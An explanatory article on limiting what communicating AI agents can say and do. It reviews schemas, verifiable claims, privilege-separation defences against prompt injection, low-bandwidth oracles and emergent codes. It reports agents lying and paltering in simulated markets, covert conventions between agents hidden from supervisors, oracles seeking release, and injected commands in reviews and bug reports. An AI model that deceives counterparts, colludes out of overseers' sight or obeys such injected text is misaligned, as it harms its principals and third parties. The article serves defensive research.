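# Restricting what communicating AI agents can say and do as a safety measure

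## What does it mean to restrict an agent's vocabulary, and what should it prevent?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observes the result. Agents that trade or work together now exchange messages mostly in ordinary prose. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that prose gives agents great flexibility but also introduces an ambiguity that the formal languages of older multi-agent systems were meant to prevent. Prose also lets one agent tell another anything, including falsehoods. Restricting an agent's vocabulary means deciding in advance which messages it can send, in the hope of excluding harmful ones.

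Restricting agents' vocabulary matters more when the agents have different owners. A company that runs every agent in a system can read their logs, rewrite their instructions and switch them off, but it can't do this to a supplier's agent. The message format is one of the few things that two owners can agree on and a platform can enforce, whatever model each agent uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and others that haggle over freight rates. The other side is still largely human, and in mid-2026 the report found few organisations that connected agents to one another by design, so most evidence about agents bargaining with agents comes from simulations.

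### One car, two agents

Suppose a seller's agent offers a used car to a buyer's agent. The seller's agent knows three facts: the car has been driven 90,000 km, it has had a major accident, and its gearbox is worn. The buyer's agent knows none of them and must decide what to pay. The car would be worth $10,000 to the buyer if it had a good gearbox and had never been in an accident, but in its actual condition it is worth $6,000. The seller would accept $5,000, so an honest deal is possible.

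Here the seller's agent is the sender and the buyer's agent is the receiver, but they swap roles whenever the buyer's agent replies. The sender's vocabulary, or message space, is the set of messages it can send. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, such as naming a price, accepting, walking away, or booking an inspection. A designer can narrow the vocabulary without changing the action space, and most of the proposals do that.

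### Restricting form, truth or meaning

A restriction on form replaces free text with a schema, a fixed template of fields and permitted values. For the car it might look like this:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Mileage | under 50,000 km; 50,000 to 100,000 km; over 100,000 km; not stated |
| Accidents | none; minor; major; not stated |
| Gearbox | good; worn; failing; not stated |

Typed handoffs between agents are appealing because software can check each message against the template and reject any that don't fit. But the software checks only the message's format, so it would accept "Accidents: none" even though that is a lie about this car.

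An agent limited to a fixed set of terms can still lie by choosing a false one, as happened in *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated second-hand market where language-model agents buy and sell phones, cameras and similar goods. Sellers pick an item's condition from fixed grades such as "good" and "like new", while the simulator records the true grade separately. Under ordinary instructions, which asked for truthful descriptions, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to overstate the grade twice. With added instructions to take money from other traders, including by overstating condition, they tried 677 times, and the platform accepted every attempt. Agents running GPT-5.5 made four attempts under the ordinary instructions and three with the added ones. The amount of lying therefore depended on both the model and its instructions.

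A restriction on truth lets the sender make only verifiable claims, which the receiver or a third party can check. The seller's agent might have to attach an insurer's signed accident record and a workshop's test certificate. It could no longer send "accidents: none", because no insurer would sign that. It could still send "not stated", and disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies what the buyer should conclude from such silence. A proof need not reveal all the underlying information. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. A seller's agent could similarly prove that the mileage is below 100,000 km without showing the full service history.

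The second-hand market gives a rough estimate of how much inspection could reduce the profit from cheating. Averaged over the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, an agent's simulated weekly earnings were $20 under ordinary instructions and $33 under instructions to exploit others. The researchers then recalculated earnings, assuming that an inspection before the buyer confirms always exposes a missing or overstated item and that the buyer then refuses it. Earnings fell to $17.65 and $18.18 respectively, so nearly all the profit from cheating disappeared. However, the simulated buyers had actually confirmed those purchases, and shipped goods came with no inspection.

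The remaining restriction is on meaning. Two agents can fill in the same schema correctly and honestly and still misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order with the fields "coffee", "03-07-2026" and "18". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. "Gearbox: worn" is also ambiguous, since one agent may take it to mean normal for the car's age and another to mean due for replacement. A grounded token removes the ambiguity by tying the symbol to something observable. For example, "worn" could stand for a certain range of slippage on a standard workshop test, regardless of what either agent would prefer it to mean.

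Grounding determines what would make a message false, but it doesn't ensure that the message is true. The seller's agent can still send "good" for a gearbox that failed the test. Nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it false, so a rule about truth depends on some rule about meaning.

### The harms

The most obvious thing a restricted vocabulary should prevent is false claims. Most of what negotiating agents tell each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that an agent loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. A rule that allows only verifiable claims directly excludes these messages.

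Prompt injection is a different problem from misleading the receiver. A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may obey a command that it finds in the data. For example, the seller's agent could add a line to the car's description saying that the buyer has raised the spending limit and wants the deal closed at once. An infected agent may also pass the command on to the agents it talks to. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Restricting the form of messages is the natural defence, since a field with four permitted values has no room for a command, but it protects only the fields it covers. In the market of Wang and colleagues, ten of the 31 typed actions, including making an offer and leaving a rating, also accept free text that the platform stores without interpreting.

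With private codes, the sender and receiver cooperate, and the victim is a third party. Suppose two sellers' agents in one market come to treat "mileage: not stated" as a sign that each will hold its price if the other does. A supervisor reading the messages sees only two careless listings. The agents have formed a convention, a meaning they share through training or experience rather than through the rules of the language. Many conventions are harmless. Restrictions on meaning are intended to prevent the ones that hide something, and restrictions on form leave fewer places to hide it. Neither kind of restriction covers signals sent outside the message, and Reid and colleagues list bid amounts and timing among the possible carriers.

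Persuasion is the hardest of these harms to define. A message can be true, contain no command and have no hidden meaning, yet still push the receiver into a bad decision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that language models may be susceptible to persuasion, adversarial framing and anchoring, in which an opening number influences the final one. Removing prose from messages eliminates sales talk but probably not anchoring, because a price alone can serve as an anchor.

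Agents may still influence each other through their actions when their words are restricted. Some evidence for this comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which pairs of agents bargain over groceries. In each round both agents name a price and send a free-text message, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask. Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both sides' price limits will take most of the gain from trade when its opponent knows only its own. The opposite happened with all five models. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers running Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured about 70% of the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* attributes this to the informed agent conceding towards its uninformed opponent's extreme opening price. An opening price is an action, so no restriction on words would remove it. Since these agents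 also exchanged text, the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be without it.

### Lying, omission, implicature and paltering

Deception means causing a receiver to hold a belief that the sender takes to be false, because this serves the sender's goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers any output that systematically produces false beliefs, including a model's honest mistakes. The narrower definition is more useful for judging restrictions, because a seller agent that is merely mistaken about a car's gearbox has no reason to look for a way around the rules, while one that profits from the buyer's false belief does. Whether a language model "takes" anything to be false is open to question, but experimenters can mostly avoid the issue by giving the sender the facts and checking whether it contradicts them.

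The seller's agent can deceive about the accident in several ways. It can lie by saying, "The car has never been in an accident." On the most common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Omitting a fact the receiver would want to know is therefore not lying, so the seller's agent has not lied if it describes the mileage and the gearbox but never mentions the accident.

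The entry allows one exception that matters a good deal for schemas. Silence can be a lie when the parties have agreed beforehand that it stands for a statement. Whoever writes the default for an empty accident field therefore decides whether leaving it empty to hide an accident is a lie or an omission. It is a lie if the market's rules say that empty means "none", and an omission if they say it means "not stated".

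Implicature is what a statement suggests beyond its literal meaning. "The gearbox gave no trouble on the drive over this morning" suggests that the gearbox is sound, though it reports only one drive. Implicature isn't dishonest in itself, and ordinary conversation depends on it. It becomes deceptive when the sender knows that the suggestion is false and relies on the receiver believing it. This is one form of paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. "It has a full service history and passed its last inspection" would also be paltering if the car had been in an accident since that inspection.

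These distinctions matter because a rule against false statements covers only lies, and negotiating agents seem more inclined to mislead or withhold information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model grade each informed agent's honesty about its own price limit, with 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true claims, 2 for withholding information, and 3 and 4 for increasing openness. When one side knew more than the other, the informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across the five models. An average near 1 could come from a mix of lies and withheld information, but they report that outright lies were rare.

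Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks. All of them test for fabricated content, nine test for omission, and only three touch on "pragmatic distortion", their term for true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. A restriction that stops agents from lying but pushes them to mislead with true statements could therefore score very well on these benchmarks.

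### How much can a message carry?

There is a simple upper limit on what a restricted message can convey. If the sender chooses one message out of k, that message carries at most log₂ k bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question between equally likely options. Written out, with X for anything the sender knows and M for the message:

I(X; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k

H(M) is the receiver's uncertainty about which message will arrive, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ k, only when all k messages are equally likely. I(X; M) is how much information the message gives about X, and it cannot exceed H(M).

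The car schema has three fields with four values each, so k = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the limit is 6 bits. A free-text message of 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, has a limit of about 475 bits. The total grows with each message, so ten messages through the car schema allow 60 bits, enough to spell out any twelve such characters for a receiver that knows the code. k must also count every option that the receiver can tell apart, so if the sender may stay silent, k is 65.

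The bound holds whatever the sender intends and however clever it is, which is rare among safety measures. But it limits only how much the sender can say, regardless of whether it is true. "50,000 to 100,000 km; none; good" and "50,000 to 100,000 km; major; worn" are both among the 64 messages, and the false one could cost the buyer up to $4,000. Shrinking the vocabulary further doesn't help. With only "sound" and "unsound" left, the limit falls to a single bit, but the seller's agent can still send the wrong word, and an honest seller can no longer explain that the damage was properly repaired.

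### Oracles with a short list of answers

In AI safety, the idea goes back to proposals for confining a very capable system. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. This design removes nearly all of the system's possible actions but leaves its vocabulary unrestricted, so a capable enough oracle might persuade people to release it. The paper found that even this narrow approach presented considerable difficulties.

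Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore restricted the answers as well. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could get itself released through some possible output. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a fixed list that its designers believe contains no such output. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

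Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that safe answers can combine into a dangerous one, a problem that also applies to trading agents. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles can each deliver part of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, and having each oracle maximize only the reward for its current answer. This remedy does not fit agents that haggle over many rounds for a single final price.

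The other difficulty is that even a short answer can have a large effect by changing the facts it describes. If an oracle picks next week's best-performing share from a list of companies, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true.

The oracle's designers can identify answers that are dangerous to read and remove them from the list before anyone asks a question. A marketplace lacks this advantage because it has to keep "Accidents: none" on its list, which is the correct answer for many cars even though it is false for others.

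## How do typed messages work, and what do they stop?

Designers of software agents restricted the form of messages long before agents were built from language models. In the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, every message carries a label such as "ask" or "tell" that identifies what the sender is doing. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced a successor, FIPA-ACL. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes FIPA-ACL as the first organised effort to standardise communication across the agent community. A FIPA message has separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the content, and its label comes from a fixed library of acts, which FIPA (2002) issued as a standard. The used-car seller's agent would describe the gearbox by sending the label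 "inform" with the content "the gearbox is good".

### A rule that the sender must believe what it says

An agent may use the label "inform" only if it believes the content. This rule is part of the language and amounts to a ban on lying. It goes further than the car schema, which accepts "Accidents: none" for any car.

Nobody could tell whether an agent was obeying the rule. Wooldridge explains in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) that FIPA defined its labels with logics of belief and intention, and that computer scientists did not know how to attribute such mental states to programs. Most programs don't mark anything in their memory as a belief, and a buyer can't look inside the seller's program. Singh notes in *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018) that FIPA's definitions also assume agents are sincere and cooperative. That assumes away the problem in a market,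 where a seller may profit from being insincere or uncooperative.

Wooldridge's own remedy replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that any program can have. An agent's local state consists of the contents of its memory and its current position in its code. Writing Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ", the definition is:

Kᵢφ holds at time u if and only if φ holds at every time v at which agent i has the same local state as at u

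Agent i may then send "inform φ" only when Kᵢφ holds, meaning that agent i knows φ. The seller's agent could inform the buyer that the mileage is below 100,000 km only if its program is never in its present state when the mileage is 100,000 km or more. The present is one of the times when the program is in that state, so an agent can know only what is true, and an agent that follows the rule never sends a false "inform".

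Checking whether an agent obeys the rules becomes the ordinary problem of proving that a program meets its specification, and Wooldridge illustrates the method with a simple example program. But the proof needs the program's code, which the seller has no reason to hand over. Even with the code, a proof would be far harder for an agent whose choices come from billions of learned numbers. Other researchers proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates. A bid at an auction binds the bidder whatever the bidder intended, and anyone can see whether the bidder pays. This works well for promises and offers, but less well for factual claims such as "the gearbox is good", unless someone can later establish what condition the gearbox was in.

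The older languages also had a more mundane weakness because they standardized a message's label but not its body. Singh describes how developers put the necessary information into the body of a "tell" message, where its meaning was ad hoc and hidden in each application's code.

Checking only the form of a message is much easier, and Wooldridge calls it trivial. Today's typed messages rely on this check. They keep the fixed fields of the older languages but drop the rule about belief.

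### Making a language model fill in a form

A language model can simply ignore a request to answer in a certain format, so developers need a way to enforce the schema. Many use constrained decoding. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability p(t) for every token t that it could write next. Constrained decoding inserts a filter before the choice. Ordinary software keeps track of the position in the schema, works out the set A of tokens that could continue a valid message, and rescales the probabilities:

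p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) for t in A, where the sum runs over all u in A; p′(t) = 0 for every other token

In the accident field of the car schema, the filter at first allows only tokens that can begin "none", "minor", "major" or "not stated". Once the model has written "none", it can only close the field. The filter runs outside the model, so the model can't write "none, and the buyer has approved $12,000", no matter what text it has read.

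The filter also makes the model choose a listed value when no listed value fits. Suppose the schema lacked the option "not stated" and the seller's advertisement didn't mention accidents. The model might give 97% of its probability to tokens outside the list, 2% to "none" and 1% to the other two options together. After rescaling, "none" would have a probability of two thirds. If the model then chose "none", the message would look the same as one based on clear evidence. A schema therefore needs a value for missing information.

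Only the party running a model can use constrained decoding on it. A buyer can't constrain the seller's agent this way, so the buyer has to check finished messages as they arrive.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Typed fields are most useful against prompt injection when they sit between untrusted text and an agent that can act. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that places them there. Developers can also train a model to resist injected commands or add a detector for them, but Jacob and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to these defences still get through.

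Privilege separation, which security engineers first used in operating systems, splits a program into a part that can use sensitive functions and a part that handles untrusted input but can't use those functions. In the Dual LLM pattern, an early version for language models, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent can store its results in an opaque variable, which the privileged agent can pass along but can't read. This is enough for summarising an email for a person, but it fails when the action has to depend on the content of the text. For example, an agent that can't read a bug report has to guess what the bug is.

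Type-directed privilege separation opens a narrow channel between the two agents:

1. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted text. It has no control over the system's actions.
2. It fills in a message, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. Each field must be an integer, a decimal number, a true-or-false value, or a choice from a list that the designer wrote in advance.
3. Structured outputs, a feature that most model providers offer, enforce the schema.
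4. The privileged agent reads the handoff, but never the original text, and chooses an action.

In the other direction the privileged agent can send anything it likes, since the quarantined agent can do no harm with it.

The security argument holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined agent. The attacker can only choose which of the handoffs that fit the schema the privileged agent receives. If none of these reads as a command, the attacker can't deliver one. For fields with listed options, the designer can confirm that there are no commands by reading the list.

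Long numbers can carry hidden text. A 30-digit integer has about 10³⁰ possible values, or roughly 100 bits, which is enough to encode 21 lower-case letters and spaces. A capable model might recognise a common code and read the text. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such "decoding attacks", and it seems wise to cap the size of each number as well. Their shopping agent does this by limiting scores to a range of 0 to 10.

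The receiver's owner can install all of this alone, which is a practical advantage. For example, the buyer's company can put a quarantined agent in front of its purchasing agent without asking any seller to change how it writes messages.

### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in a defended and an undefended version. All three have to use untrusted text to do their jobs, so the Dual LLM pattern would not be enough.

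The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products copied from real listings. Given a request for a product with certain features and a certain price, it searches the store and buys something. The attacker is a reviewer who tries to stop the agent from buying one product by adding a fake safety alert to a review. The alert claims that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

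The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email and has access to its user's calendar. The attacker is the person it emails, who asks for the whole calendar, including private event descriptions. In the defended version, the quarantined agent reduces the email thread to a list of proposed times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots, and puts the meeting description into an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the calendar, and a separate agent that never sees the attacker's emails writes the reply.

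The bug-fixing agent repairs software using bug reports from GitHub, a site where anyone can report a problem with a public project. The attacker adds a sentence to the report, asking the agent to create an unrelated file. The handoff in this case had to be much more detailed. It contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three repair sizes, and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the suspected location of the bug. Files are identified by number because a name would be free text, whereas ordinary software can look up a number in a trusted list of files.

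A planner agent then reads the handoff and a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in ordinary prose. Prose is safe here because the planner never read the attacker's text. A quarantined judge, which has seen the bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent works from that plan and the handoff. A compromised judge could pick the worst plan, but it couldn't change what any of the plans say.

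| Agent | Model | Task success without defence | Task success with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains in shopping and scheduling are probably noise, since they amount to three more successes among 500 shopping requests and one more among 100 email threads. But the defence did not visibly reduce success in either task. A good schema was easy to find for both, because a meeting time is already a choice from a list and a set of reviews is mostly a judgement of the product.

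On bug fixing, however, the defended agent repaired 81 of the 180 bugs, about a third fewer than the 123 repaired by the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural-language context in bug reports. A report may explain what the user expected or include a short program that triggers the fault, and the handoff has no field for either. They point out that the defended agent's 45% success rate is close to the 48% that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, achieved without any defence. They settled on this schema after considerable testing on a separate set of bug reports, so the result doesn't come from a careless first attempt.

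The zeros follow from the design, so rewording the attack shouldn't change them. Otherwise they would be weak evidence, since each case used one fixed attack text and a cleverer attacker might do better. But the guarantee covers only the text that passes through the quarantined agent. The defended shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, and the design treats only the reviews as untrusted. If the seller is the adversary, the product description is the obvious place for an injected command.

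The scheduling agent may be vulnerable to an attack that spans two meetings. When it books a meeting, the system copies the sealed description into the user's calendar, which the privileged agent can read. An attacker could hide a command in one meeting's description for the agent to read while arranging the next. The designer could prevent this by not letting the agent read descriptions. The experiment wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it scored each email thread separately.

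### Separation with free text left in

Typed separation combines two measures, the split between agents and the restricted format, and its results don't show how much each contributes. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the two separately, although with a much looser format. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that use many tools. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao started with 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge's first phase and kept the 649 that also worked against a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini.

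In the split version, a reader agent sees the emails but can only store a summary. An actor agent can send email but sees only the summary. This split alone cut successful attacks from 649 to two. A single agent made to write its summary in JSON, a standard format of named fields, still left 92 successes, or about 14%. With both measures, no attack succeeded.

So the split accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks, and the drop from two successes to none is too small to show much about the format. This doesn't mean that typed fields add little, because this format still allowed free text. The JSON summary had fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items, and the summary of the body was ordinary prose. By the counting bound for restricted messages, such a format excludes almost nothing. Injected content leaked into 63.7% of the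 reader's summaries. Cheng and Tsao suggest that it did no damage because it arrived without the persuasive framing of the original email. If that is right, the protection depended on how the actor agent happened to respond, whereas a handoff without free text would have kept the content out.

The test probably makes the defences look more effective than they are, for two reasons. First, the 649 attacks were included because they had beaten the single agent once, and a model whose output varies might have resisted some of them on a second attempt, even with no defence. Second, the attackers had written them for older systems with a single agent. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to still work after being summarised, and they warn that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to put workable instructions into the JSON fields.

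### Typed limits on actions

The reader agent in OpenClaw couldn't send email because the platform never gave it an email tool. This restricts the agent's action space, and it works much like restricting messages, because a tool call is itself a typed message, sent to software, with a name and parameters. Designers can therefore limit which tools an agent may call and which values it may enter.

Progent, a 2025 system, applies this idea in general form. Cheng and Tsao say it restricts each agent's tools through a dynamic policy language. For the car purchase, such a policy might let the buyer's agent pay only the registered seller and no more than $10,000. An injected command to pay $12,000 would fail even if the agent accepted it.

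CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), protects both the flow of text and the actions. Jacob and colleagues describe it as extending the Dual LLM pattern with capabilities and security policies. In computer security, a capability is a permission attached to a particular program or piece of data. A policy could, for example, let an agent send a document only to people who already have access to it. According to Jacob and colleagues, CaMeL returns no content from the quarantined agent to the privileged one. It therefore can't support decisions that depend on that content, which typed handoffs were meant to allow.

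Limits on actions hold regardless of what caused the action, including a lie, but they only cap the damage. With a limit of $10,000, the buyer's agent can still pay $9,500 for a car worth $6,000, because this payment looks the same as a fair payment for a better car.

### A valid field with a false value

Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent manipulation through misinformation or deception. As with the car schema, a false message fits the format as well as a true one.

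In the shopping example, suppose a poor backpack has five honest reviews, and the quarantined agent gives them support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, for a median of 3. The seller then posts six invented reviews that praise the backpack. Each scores 10, which raises the median to 10. The privileged agent buys the backpack, even though every value is an integer in the permitted range, no review contains a command, and the quarantined agent has summarised each one correctly.

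Using a median helps against a lone attacker, since a single invented review would raise the median only from 3 to 3.5. A review can also contain an injected command to award it 10 points, and the quarantined agent may well obey. But if that agent scores each review separately, the command gains the attacker no more than an enthusiastic fake review would. The typed channel has turned a prompt injection into an ordinary false rating. This is an improvement because a false rating can't make the agent hand over a password, but online shops have struggled with false ratings for years.

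How much harm a false value does depends on what else the receiver can observe. A malicious bug report might lead the quarantined agent to name the wrong lines of code as the source of a fault. The privileged agent can read those lines and run tests, so it has some chance of noticing. But the shopping agent can't examine the backpack, and the buyer's agent in the car example can't check the car unless it books an inspection.

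The problem is worse when agents trade directly, because the seller's agent fills in the form itself and there are no other reviewers to offset its claim.

### Current protocols still carry prose

Any protection from typed fields also depends on what else the agents exchange. Sander and colleagues examined nine open-source protocols for language-model agents, selected in July 2025. The seven that connect agents with each other all carry free text as well as structured data. One of the seven, Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), lets agents work on shared tasks and exchange messages, files and structured data. Two companies that use A2A could agree to accept only structured data, but they would have to add and enforce this rule themselves. Sander and colleagues also report that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement are largely absent from all nine protocols.

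The other two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and agents.json, connect agents with tools and data. Sander and colleagues class both as purely structured, but this describes their purpose more than their contents. A document that an agent fetches through MCP is still text and can contain an injected command.

Two of the seven, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let the agents negotiate the format while they run. Under Agora, agents begin in natural language, agree on a plain-text description of a more efficient format, and then switch to it. This saves effort but works against the purpose of a restricted vocabulary, because a typed handoff gets its security from a designer who has examined the permitted values in advance. If the two agents write the schema, they also decide what it can express, so a dishonest seller's agent can influence which facts the schema has fields for.

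Proposals that rely more on structure also leave gaps. In *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2025) argue for a universal protocol modelled on telephone networks, with three core message types. PLAN expresses an intention, ACT calls a tool, and OBSERVE returns a result. Every PLAN message must include free text, in a field named "natural_language". LACP also requires a cryptographic signature on every message. In the paper's tests, this enlarged a 1,964-byte message by 30% and added 0.03 milliseconds of delay. The signature lets the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show whether the message is true, although it may help the buyer prove later that the seller sent a lie.

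*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) comes closer to a typed negotiation. In this system for personal agents, one agent calls for proposals and others reply with offers, which it accepts or rejects. An offer contains a value, a time and conditions, and a gateway checks each message against its schema before delivery. The messages can still carry text written by a language model, and validation accepts any string in a text field. Lorenzoni and colleagues state that schema validation mitigates prompt injection, but they ran only scripted agents and no attacks, so their results don't show whether the checks would stop an attacker. In their longest test, 12 agents completed 806 rounds of negotiation in 12 hours with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds, which shows that checking every message takes little time.

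A company that deals with outside agents can limit what reaches its own privileged agent without waiting for the protocols to change. Its software can pass the fixed-choice fields of each message directly to the privileged agent and send any prose to a quarantined agent first. The quarantined agent turns the prose into a few more typed values, and only those reach the privileged agent. Their accuracy depends on both the seller's honesty and the quarantined agent's reading of the text.

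## What do learning agents do with a small set of symbols?

Agents decide when to send each of the values that a schema's designer permits. If training rewards them only for how a conversation turns out, they may come to use a value in a way the designer never intended. Researchers in emergent communication study an extreme case, in which agents are given symbols that mean nothing and develop meanings for them during training.

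### How a symbol gets a meaning

The basic experiment is a signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes a version in which the sender sees an object and sends a message made of arbitrary symbols. The receiver sees the message and several candidate objects, and picks one. Both agents earn a reward if it is the object the sender saw.

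At first the sender chooses symbols at random and the receiver guesses. Suppose the sender sends symbol 7 for a red triangle and the receiver picks the red triangle. The reward makes both choices slightly more likely next time, and after many rounds the pair reliably uses symbol 7 for red triangles. Nothing in the game favours 7 over any other symbol, so another pair of agents would probably settle on a different code.

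Around 2016 several groups, including Foerster and colleagues, began training neural networks on games like this. Some reported that the agents had invented languages people could read. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined when that happens.

### Fewer symbols and a more readable code

The game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees one object. An asking agent can't see it but has a task, such as "find the colour and the shape". The asker sends one symbol, the answerer replies with one symbol, and they repeat this once. The asker then names the two attributes. Both agents score 1 if the pair is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

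Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with smaller vocabularies, and in the last setting they also erased the answerer's memory between the two rounds.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Possible pairs of answers | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right on new objects | At least one right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
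| 64 | 64 | 4,096 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | 144 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | erased | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave every object its own pairs of symbols, so that "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for a filled red triangle. The asker identified the object from the pair and reported whichever attributes it needed. This code has no pairs for objects that never came up in training. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) notes similar behavior in other experiments, where senders use the channel's full capacity because receivers can tell longer messages apart more easily.

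When the asker had three symbols and the answerer had twelve, the asker used its first symbol to convey the task, and the answerer's two replies together encoded one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The meaning of a symbol changed with the task and the round, so no symbol consistently meant "red".

A readable code appeared only in the last setting. The asker's X came to mean "what colour?", Y "what shape?" and Z "what style?". If the object was a filled red square, the asker could send Y and receive 2 for "square", then send X and receive 4 for "red". A supervisor would need to read both sides of the conversation, because the answer 1 meant "blue" after X but "triangle" after Y.

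The counting bound on messages explains part of this result. Identifying one of 64 objects takes 6 bits. Two answers from a vocabulary of 12 can carry about 7.2 bits, so the answerer could still identify the object. Two answers from a vocabulary of four carry only 4 bits, so the answerer has to take account of the question. But 16 answer pairs are still enough for an arbitrary code covering the 16 pairs of values, provided the answerer knows which round it is in, and erasing its memory removed that knowledge. Because Kottur and colleagues shrank the vocabulary and erased the memory at the same time, we can't tell from their experiment how much each change contributed.

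The agents answered perfectly on the training objects in all three settings, so a company that tracked only its agents' success would not notice if their code was unreadable. The test set had only about 13 objects, with six tasks each, and even the readable code failed on a quarter of those cases.

Later researchers have kept the signalling game but changed its setup. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) had two teams compete, each with an asker and an answerer, which helped a language emerge faster and generalise better. *CtD* (2026) has the receiver pick out several targets at once. In both papers, agents that exchange messages within a team or pair still share a goal.

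### Messages that nobody acts on

The asker in Kottur's game depends on the answerer's messages, so success shows the agents are communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that in more complex environments, researchers first have to establish whether the agents use the messages.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages looked meaningful but had almost no effect. In each round, two agents saw a table of payoffs filled with new random numbers, exchanged symbols and then acted. One agent's symbols clearly predicted its own next action. On a measure of this link, agents in the smallest games scored 0.202. Lowe and colleagues also trained new agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before the other agent saw it. These messages couldn't help the other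 agent, but the score was almost the same, at 0.198.

The link arose because each agent used the same layers of a neural network to choose its action and its message, so information about the action ended up in the message. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two choices separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. In the original agents, changing the message made practically no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

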